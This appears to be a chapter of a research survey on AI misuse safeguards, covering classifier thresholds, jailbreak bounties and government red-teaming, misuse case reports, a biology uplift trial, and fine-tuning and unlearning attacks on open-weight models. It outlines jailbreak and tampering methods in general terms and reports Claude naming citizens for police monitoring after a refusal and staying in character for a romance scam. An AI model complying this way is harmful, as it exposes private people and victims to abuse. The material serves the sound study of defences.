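Suppose a classifier gives a chemistry student's question a score of 0.6, an open request for a nerve agent 0.9 and a disguised one 0.55. A threshold of 0.7 stops only the open request. To catch the disguised one, the developer has to lower the threshold to 0.55, which also blocks the student's question. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while adding no more than half a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary multi-turn chats. They set separate limits for two other sets of requests.

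Running a large classifier on every message takes a lot of compute, so newer systems work in steps. For GPT-5.6, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner assigns each answer to a risk category and blocks answers in the most serious ones. On the two larger models in the family, probes also monitor the model's activations and can pause an answer midway while another system checks it.

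OpenAI tested this system on high-risk examples that it had chosen to be difficult. The system flagged 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. The lower rate in cybersecurity fits the earlier point that general skills are harder to police than a narrow body of dangerous knowledge.

Account monitoring uses evidence that builds up over time. OpenAI may send an account that reaches a set level of risk to a more thorough automated review, and in some cases to a human reviewer. The company can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for a programme for verified professionals, or ban the user. Business customers can attach an identifier to each of their own users' requests, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

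### Anthropic's tests of its own classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it got the model to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

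The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, and none contained more than five when the researchers required full detail. One report seemed to succeed at first, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer.

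The result was strong, but the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. It blocked more than 95% of automated attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. But the bounty hunters never attacked this version, so the 2025 study did not show that a single system could be both usable and resistant to determined attackers.

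Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) filled much of that gap in the follow-up study, *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran similar bounties on four systems that each refused less than 0.1% of real traffic. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got adequate answers to at least six of eight target questions, and universal if it got adequate answers to all eight.

| System | Test queries | High-risk jailbreaks | High-risk jailbreaks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty |
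|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

The first system has the same basic design as the 2025 prototype. When its threshold was set at a level customers could accept, testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours of work. Much of the prototype's resistance may therefore have come from its high refusal rate.

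Cunningham and colleagues consider the last system ready for general use. Its probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a larger classifier. The final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's. Out of a million queries, the larger classifier would check about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. The system uses about a fortieth of the computing power of the second system in the table. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak and no universal one in an estimated 1,736 hours.

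A single jailbreak is too few for a precise comparison. If the last system were as weak as the first, its 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. So the last system is probably better than the first, but the test cannot show that it is better than the two in between. The bounties also differed in their questions and payments.

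Experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty can therefore miss jailbreaks that better-equipped people would find.

Layered defences can fail when the layers share weaknesses. In the study, the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a small classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, although the second classifier needed far more computing power than the probe. The probe, which reads the model's activations, seems to catch some attacks that look innocent as text. OpenAI likewise trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers, hoping the two will fail on different requests.

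Getting past a safeguard may also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions using two jailbreaks. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A novice could not easily tell the wrong answers from the right ones, so a loss like this gives real protection against misuse. But that protection isn't dependable, because OpenAI's best jailbreak lowered performance on CyberGym by less than one percentage point.

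### The UK government's tests

The UK AI Security Institute tests safeguards in cooperation with the companies that build them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These jailbreaks got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

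However, jailbreaking had come to require much more effort. The institute tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak on the first system. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required inventing a new jailbreak.

This comparison covers one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it is not good evidence that the effort will rise 40-fold every six months. The institute found much less progress elsewhere, and basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Even within one model, the biology safeguards could take much longer to break than the others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a December 2025 talk, institute researcher Davies gave examples of five hours for biology and 10 minutes for other harmful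 content.

More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into it. This supports the view that engineering can achieve a lot, but it also means that companies can't rely on greater capability alone to make their models safe.

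In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours of human effort needed to find a jailbreak may become a less useful measure of security, because a program can do part of the searching.

The institute's tests of OpenAI's models in 2026 focused on cybersecurity. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but the institute did not verify the final version.

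OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 more intensively than any of its earlier models. It used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 10% of the CyberGym tasks while the safeguards were running, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. Four private companies also tested the safeguards, starting more than a month before launch, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found.

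The UK institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Seven hundred thousand hours of computing had evidently not been enough to find every jailbreak that a few skilled people could find quickly. Some jailbreaks let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them, apparently with its abilities intact. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

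### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

FAR.AI tested how well four leading models resisted the same set of common attacks. Timm and colleagues assembled 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. They combined these at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand. The team screened each jailbreak in two rounds on small samples of harmful requests, then tried those that passed on all 72 requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in the domain.

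| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 assembled by an expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's jailbreaks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 did about as well as Grok 4.3 or worse. This suggests that the company had worked on biology in particular.

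The dollar figures estimate what it would cost to run FAR.AI's own tools until they found a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* acknowledges that attackers don't necessarily pay these prices, and that a skilled one might find a jailbreak much more easily. The $14,000 is a statistical lower limit.

A test that finds no working combinations can still miss many. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share of all combinations that work is probably below about 0.3%. But the components can form more than 100 million combinations, so about 300,000 could still work.

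FAR.AI's scoring may also have hidden some successes. In a sample of 600 attempts across all domains, its automated evaluators missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted only 2.3% of failures as successes. If they missed successes at that rate everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. This would make every model look somewhat safer than it was, though it could hardly explain the gap between 385 and zero.

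FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the UK institute's results. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the institute jailbroke in six hours. In July 2026 it found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, days after OpenAI published the institute's successes against the same family of models. The institute also had far more information than an ordinary user, and the two teams defined a universal jailbreak slightly differently.

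The two sets of tests together suggest that a person who combines well-known techniques will probably fail on the best-protected models but succeed with little effort on others. They also suggest that an expert who studies one of the best-protected models and adjusts the attack to its responses has a good chance of succeeding.

### Results on newer models

The news digest Improve the News reports in *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos AI Model to Public With Safety Guards* that outside testers had found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model using only prompts. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A finding by Amazon led to a similar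 dispute.

The classifiers appear to work well when nobody is trying to evade them. In Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8, the model that takes over flagged requests. Fable 5's underlying model scored far higher without the classifiers.

Anthropic kept a wide safety margin for the later Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, but that does not rule out less serious ones.

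OpenAI reports that refusal training works much better in GPT-6 Astra than in the earlier GPT-5.6. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by a factor of nearly five. OpenAI says the improvement extends to longer tasks, where GPT-5.6 had been vulnerable. Astra also combines refusal training with account monitoring by refusing a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk.

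These are the developers' own results on tests they chose. GPT-5.6 also did well in OpenAI's internal testing before the UK institute broke it, so I would give more weight to an outside test of Astra than to the 91.5%.

### Repeated attempts

A simple formula gives the effect of trying again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

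1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The term 1 − *p* is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power *k* gives the chance that all *k* attempts fail.

The best-known figure for repeated attempts is for prompt injection, in which an attacker gives an AI system specially written inputs, often hidden in a web page or email it reads. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that such attacks succeeded about half the time when the attacker had ten tries. The figure comes from developers' reports on models released between April 2024 and July 2025. It doesn't measure how often people jailbreak a model to get help with a crime, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

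If at least one of ten independent tries succeeds half the time, each try has about a 6.7% chance of success. At least one of fifty tries would succeed 97% of the time. A developer that tested each attack only once would report that its model resisted 93% of them, which makes the same model look much safer.

If 8.5% of attempts get past Astra's refusals and the attempts are independent, somebody who makes ten has a 59% chance of getting past at least once. For GPT-5.6 Sol, where 41% of attempts get past, the chance is over 99%. These figures leave out the classifiers, which would stop many of the attempts that the models did not refuse.

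The formula's weak point is its assumption that attempts are independent. Suppose that a certain attack always works on half of the systems tested and never works on the other half. Ten tries will succeed against half of the systems, and another 90 will add nothing. Real attempts probably fall somewhere between this case and full independence, because somebody who rewords a failed prompt is often repeating the same mistake. The formula therefore tends to overstate how much simple persistence helps. An attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, because *p* rises from one attempt to the next.

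The number of answers an attacker needs also matters. Sharma and colleagues made a rough estimate based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a weapon required ten steps and the attacker had a 60% chance of getting full details on each, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation treats the steps as independent and ignores what the attacker could learn from partial answers or from a library. With a universal jailbreak, the steps are not independent, because an attacker who succeeds on one is very likely to succeed on the rest.

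### From expert testers to ordinary misusers

An expert test can show that a safeguard has a weakness, but not how many criminals will find it. The UK institute's testers knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, could read the safety reasoner's chain of thought and learned immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Ordinary users learn only that the model refused or that the answer stopped, and they may not know which safeguard was responsible.

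Most people who want to misuse a model are much less skilled at jailbreaking than the testers. The institute expected a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar jailbreak. Account monitoring could catch a slow and clumsy attacker in that time, but the published times do not show whether it would have caught the testers.

In other respects, expert tests may underestimate the danger. Anthropic's bounty paid at most $15,000 for a jailbreak, and participants could earn a reward for answers with half the usual detail, so they had little reason to seek more detailed ones. A state intelligence service might spend a thousand times as much. The tests also involve tens or hundreds of people working for weeks or months, whereas a popular model has millions of users for as long as it is available.

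The tests are better evidence of whether jailbreaks work than of how much harm they could cause. The UK institute cautions that a model's willingness to answer is not a measure of risk, since the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

Ordinary misusers also do not have to find their own jailbreaks. In the UK institute's comparison, the 10-minute success used a jailbreak that somebody else had already published. Once a jailbreak is published, protection depends less on how long an expert took to develop it than on how quickly the host blocks it.

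## What recorded misuse and uplift trials show

In many of the misuse cases published by AI developers, the attackers did not need an elaborate jailbreak. Some asked for work that looked ordinary, and others split a suspicious job into pieces that each looked ordinary. The developer usually closed the accounts only after the attacker had received some help, and in a few cases only after the attacker had a finished product.

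### Cases from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and illicit distillation, in which a rival developer secretly collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. Almost all the cases involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, and only one, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos model. That is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three of the nine months, so people had little time to misuse it and Anthropic had little time to detect misuse.

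Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they are not typical of misuse. The table covers eight of them.

| Case | What Claude refused | How the case came to light | What the attackers had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage linked to the Russian state | No refusals reported | Not stated | Stolen mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 identity records |
| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters gang | No refusals reported | Anthropic's own detection | Taken data from about 200 customers of one software company |
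| Spying software made in Iran | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Not stated | Built and tested the software |
| Guided weapons in Yemen | Many requests | Internal investigation | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| Phone surveillance in Mali | No refusals reported | Not stated | Supplied a platform that the client then installed |
| Fake dating profiles run from China | Almost nothing | Not stated | Chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
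| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | The most aggressive request | A tip from outside investigators | Broadcast propaganda daily |
| About 70 fake news sites run from France | No refusals reported | Internal investigation | Published at least 8,913 articles, which drew little response |

Refusals worked best against people who stated their purpose. The Iranian developer got much further by dividing the project into small web-development tasks across separate sessions, because no single task revealed the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this weakness.

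Some users responded to a refusal by asking again. Claude refused to write a weekly report for a user linked to Chinese domestic security, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for the police to monitor or question. The refusal in the Central African Republic was more effective. The operator wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but after the refusal settled for a story with anonymous sources.

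Missing context does not explain every failure. The dating apps' instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, which hid the fraud. But in a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning and stayed in character anyway, a failure that better training might have prevented. In some of these exchanges, users had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

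Monitoring limited the damage most when an operation still needed Claude. Anthropic banned the consultant who had designed Mali's surveillance platform, which could cover about 25 million SIM cards, but the ban did not affect the platform because it runs on local models. The Yemeni group had likewise built a simulation toolkit that works offline. By contrast, Anthropic stopped the French network before it built a real audience.

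Account checks can also identify the wrong person. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. The activist attacked 42 targets, mostly political organisations and their suppliers, and got inside at least 14.

The distillation case involving Fable gives some direct evidence for the weakest-link argument. According to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. Its employees chose those models because they judged the safeguards weaker. Anthropic has a commercial interest in exposing rivals who copy its models, but in this account one of the weak links is Anthropic's own older model.

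### The biological cases

Anthropic's five biological cases involve working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. Each project could have contributed to medicine or to a weapon, and the scientists may not have known the purpose of their work. Anthropic notes that the Soviet weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

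Investigators could more easily establish that the users had hidden their locations. In two of the cases, the stated reason for the ban was that the person had used Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve. A company can enforce that rule without judging a scientist's intent, which a prosecutor bringing a weapons charge would have to prove.

The safeguards had mixed results. In one case, a classifier blocked every request related to a worrying project. Anthropic then banned the accounts of the platform the scientists had used to reach Claude, but the platform's operator returned within days and later used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. In another case, classifiers on the stronger models confined a researcher to older ones, which gave mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis. This is perhaps the best evidence in the report that a safeguard reduced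 uplift, although the estimate is Anthropic's own.

The classifiers largely let the other three projects through. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application for research that aimed to weaken a virus. In the last two cases, the classifier worked as designed, because Anthropic had built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and these users were experts studying new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier alone cannot allow the beneficial uses of such research while preventing the harmful ones.

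These five cases are also unusual. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

Case studies show what kinds of misuse can happen but not how often. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network, but those accounts had some of the highest risk scores.

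The score runs from 0 to 100 and is the sum of ratings for how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. An account can therefore score fairly high without any known victim, so the score measures how worried a defender should be rather than the chance that an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this. The ratio rose from about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones to about 2.5 for every two. If the mix of people misusing Claude had stayed the same, Anthropic would have had to become roughly two and a half times better at finding higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That is possible, but it would be a large improvement in six months.

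The study has another selection problem. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and a person who uses Claude for a whole attack leaves more detail than someone who asks for one script. The percentages therefore cannot be applied to everyone who misuses AI for hacking.

A user's technical sophistication was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), explaining about 8% of the variation. This fits Anthropic's view that AI lets less skilled people run operations that used to require a team. In the September cases, the techniques were mostly familiar, and AI mainly supplied labour.

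### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's latest comparable report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026), covers two influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under false names. The Russian one ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 for its reach, higher than any operation it had previously disrupted.

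AI seems to have contributed little to that reach. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior. In most cases OpenAI did not see them using it for campaign material, though they did use it to help forge "leaked" documents. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees, who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians. A model that refused all the operators' requests would have inconvenienced them, but they would still have had the centre and its staff.

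However, the internal reports were useful to OpenAI because they described the operation. A more careful group could write its reports on a private model and leave OpenAI much less to find.

Outsiders can sometimes check such findings. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) accused a self-described Israeli think tank, the International Burke Institute, of being a Russian front, though one with small audiences. Fortune (2026) contacted a woman listed as an author on the institute's website, who had not known it was using her name. The institute denied that it was illegitimate. Journalists could test OpenAI's accusation because the website was public, but they have no similar way to check what a user typed into ChatGPT.

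### Misuse that nobody records

A threat report covers only the misuse that a company detected and chose to publish. Outsiders don't know how much it detected but kept private, and no one knows how much it missed. According to Anthropic, no AI company had published evidence of possible biological misuse of its services before September 2026. By then, the activity had been going on for months.

Companies have reasons to publish cases that make them look vigilant. Anthropic's report is more credible because it includes embarrassing failures, such as a Chinese security bureau that used Claude across many sessions without any intervention. But every case in it ends with a ban, because Anthropic could only report the operations it found.

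Even the best-informed host sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) found that attackers seldom use only one platform and may use several AI models at different stages. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another developer to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model for pictures. Cooperation between hosts helps, as when a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a campaign of fake grassroots posts in Kenya.

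An open-weight model may have no host monitoring its use, and Casper and colleagues point out that researchers struggle to track how people use such models. Most of the public evidence about misuse therefore comes from models whose developers monitor use. If criminals moved from Claude to a model on their own computers, Anthropic would record less misuse, but the public would be no safer.

Abusive imagery is the main documented exception. People have modified open-weight image models to make synthetic child sexual abuse images, and Casper and colleagues report that these modified models have become the most common tools for the purpose. Their sources include the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove such images. Investigators can find the images once people share them, whereas a phishing email from a private model looks much like any other.

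This is strong evidence that criminals will use altered open-weight models when those models do what the criminals want. It is weaker evidence about how often criminals use the thousands of available altered text models to attempt other crimes, where a model's output is only a first step.

### A trial with 153 novices

The best published test of whether AI helps people with laboratory work is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet along with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

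The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from an inventory. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

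The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers cannot explain the result.

Some results suggested a smaller benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached the stage. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

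So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete them. With the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On the main measure, the results are compatible with AI lowering the completion rate from 6.6% to 1.6% or raising it to 17%.

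The null result may also reflect how people used the models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences, which a novice would struggle to notice. A real attacker might spend longer learning to use AI, but would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, steps the trial left out.

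One of the two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members might welcome evidence that their models are not very dangerous. This is a minor concern, because the researchers registered their main measure in advance and the funders had no authority over the design. The age of the results is a bigger concern, because OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 before the trial had finished, and both companies' models have improved a great deal since.

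### Why developers tightened safeguards anyway

Developers cannot wait for such a trial before each release. Many instead set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. They judge whether a model has reached a threshold mostly by testing the model itself.

Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, was well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It therefore aimed its safeguards mostly at novices. Anthropic could no longer rule out that its 2026 models could meaningfully help experts, so it released Fable 5 with much broader restrictions on biology.

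This decision is consistent with the trial, because Hong and colleagues studied novices using older models, while Anthropic was worried about experts using newer ones. An expert can spot a wrong genetic sequence and ask a better question, so a model that barely helps a student may help a virologist considerably. But Anthropic acted because it could not rule out a danger, not because it had measured one. Its decision is therefore good evidence of how the company handles uncertainty, but only weak evidence that Fable would help anyone make a weapon.

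### What low uplift would mean

If AI gives attackers little uplift, both safeguards and laws about models matter less. Suppose that *N* people attempt an attack each year, that each has a chance *p* of succeeding without AI, and that AI multiplies this chance by *u*. The number of extra successful attacks due to AI is

*N* × *p* × (*u* − 1)

Suppose 100 people attempt an attack and five would succeed without AI. If *u* is 1.4, seven succeed with AI. A perfect safeguard on every model would prevent two of those attacks, as would a law forcing every developer to install one. If *u* is 1, neither the safeguard nor the law would prevent any. Controls on dangerous materials could also stop some of the other five, so low uplift strengthens the case for defences outside the model.

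A small uplift can still justify a lot of effort if each attack is catastrophic. AI might also lead more people to attempt attacks. If the number of attempts rose from 100 to 150 while *u* stayed at 1.4, an average of 10.5 attacks would succeed, and AI would account for 5.5 of them instead of two. The trial could not measure whether AI increases the number of attempts, because the researchers recruited the participants and paid them to attempt the tasks.

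In fraud, uplift comes mostly from the number of attempts. The dating-app studio had Claude send about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, or nearly 170,000 a day. If a human worker could write 1,000 a day, the studio would have needed about 170 people to match that. Hacking is similar, in that one person has run campaigns that used to need several. Hosted models' safeguards barely slowed the dating apps. They are generally strongest in biology, where the only large trial found little benefit to novices. Developers can defend that priority because a pathogen could kill so many people, but it leaves mainly banks, app stores and the police to deal with the misuse that has the clearest recorded uplift.

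## Whether protection can last in a downloadable model

People can undo the safeguards of any model they have downloaded if they train it further for long enough and on enough data. Casper and colleagues accept this and argue that developers can only hope to make the work laborious. Removing refusals takes very little work. Restoring knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data takes much more, but researchers have tested this only on fairly small models.

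### Why refusals come off so easily

Downloading a model does not include the external safeguards that run on the host's servers. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia have published separate safety classifiers to run alongside their open-weight models, but users can leave them out. The UK AI Security Institute still considers such tools useful because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers and give honest companies something to build into their products. Only the safeguards built into the model remain against someone who means harm and knows how to run it.

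Refusal training is the most familiar of these safeguards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that hardly change. Since refusal training leaves a poison recipe in the weights, someone who fine-tunes the model to comply doesn't have to teach it any chemistry. The model only needs to learn a general habit of answering, which spreads from a few examples to requests of every kind.

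By 2023, researchers had shown that fine-tuning a model on a few harmful examples could suppress its refusals. They had also shown that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken refusals, so a clinic that adapts a model to its medical notes might weaken them by accident.

Newer open-weight models are still vulnerable to tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. It gave the models' answers to harmful requests a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, at least one such attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

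The condition about general ability matters because clumsy tampering can ruin a model. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the condition, their most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. It would answer nearly anything, but its answers would be of little use to a criminal. This loss of ability protects the public only from people who tamper with a model themselves and do it badly. By November 2025, Casper could find about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that other people had already fine-tuned to lack safeguards.

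Making a model larger does not seem to protect it from tampering either. In early tests, models with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters scored 0.86 and 0.93 after tampering, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for 8-billion-parameter models from the same families under the same kind of attack. The larger models may have scored higher partly because they write better answers.

### Fine-tuning services on hosted models

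Customers who fine-tune a hosted model through its API never receive the weights. They upload a dataset, the host trains a private copy of the model on it, and they send requests to that copy. Fine-tuning weakens refusals here for the same reason it does in a downloaded model. O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which researchers removed GPT-4's refusal training this way.

Hosts responded by screening the data that customers upload. According to Hossain and colleagues, researchers have since found training data that passes the screening and still makes the model harmful. Casper and colleagues list how to reliably detect disguised data as an unsolved problem.

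However, besides screening, a host can add safety examples to the customer's training run, repair the model afterwards, keep its classifiers running on the finished copy and close the account. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this. Fine-tuning through a host therefore puts only the safeguards trained into the model at risk, and those are the only safeguards left once the model is downloaded.

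### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge that refusal training leaves in place. It requires two collections of text, a forget set on the hazardous subject and a retain set on everything the developer wants to keep.

Researchers often use a method called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) as the standard of comparison. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, describe its two aims, which are to make the model's internal values random on the forget set and to preserve them on the retain set. The published objective adds a term for each:

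*L* = *F* + *αR*

*F* = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *cu*‖² over the forget set

*R* = average of ‖*h*(*x*) − *h*₀(*x*)‖² over the retain set

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations at one layer of the model for a passage *x*, and *h*₀(*x*) is the corresponding list from the original model. The vector *u* is a random direction chosen at the start, *c* sets its length, and *α* sets how much the retain term counts. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two lists. Training adjusts the weights to make *L* small.

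Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the original model produced (3, 1) for a passage on virology and (1, 4) for a soup recipe. If the random target *cu* is (−2, 6), *F* starts at 5² + 5², or 50, and *R* starts at zero. Training moves the virology activations towards (−2, 6), which later layers cannot use, and adds a penalty if the soup recipe's activations change at all.

A model can satisfy this objective without losing any facts. It can simply recognise virology and scramble it. Fine-tuning then only has to stop the scrambling, which is much easier than teaching the model virology.

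Rathi and Radford's results fit this explanation. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and measured how well each model predicted medical text. After RMU, their models predicted it much worse than models trained with most medical text filtered out. But once fine-tuning began, the RMU models improved almost immediately, while the filtered models improved gradually. At 1.8 billion parameters, the most thoroughly filtered model needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to catch up with an ordinary model. A model's performance on a subject at release is therefore a poor guide to how much fine-tuning it would take to teach it that subject.

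### Training that anticipates tampering

Ordinary safety training improves the model as it stands. Tamper-resistant training tries to improve what the model would become after somebody had modified it. The developer makes a temporary copy, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker might, and measures how harmful it has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less, and repeats the cycle with other simulated attacks. In outline, the developer looks for weights *θ* that minimise

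average over attacks *a* of *H*(*a*(*θ*)) + *λD*(*θ*)

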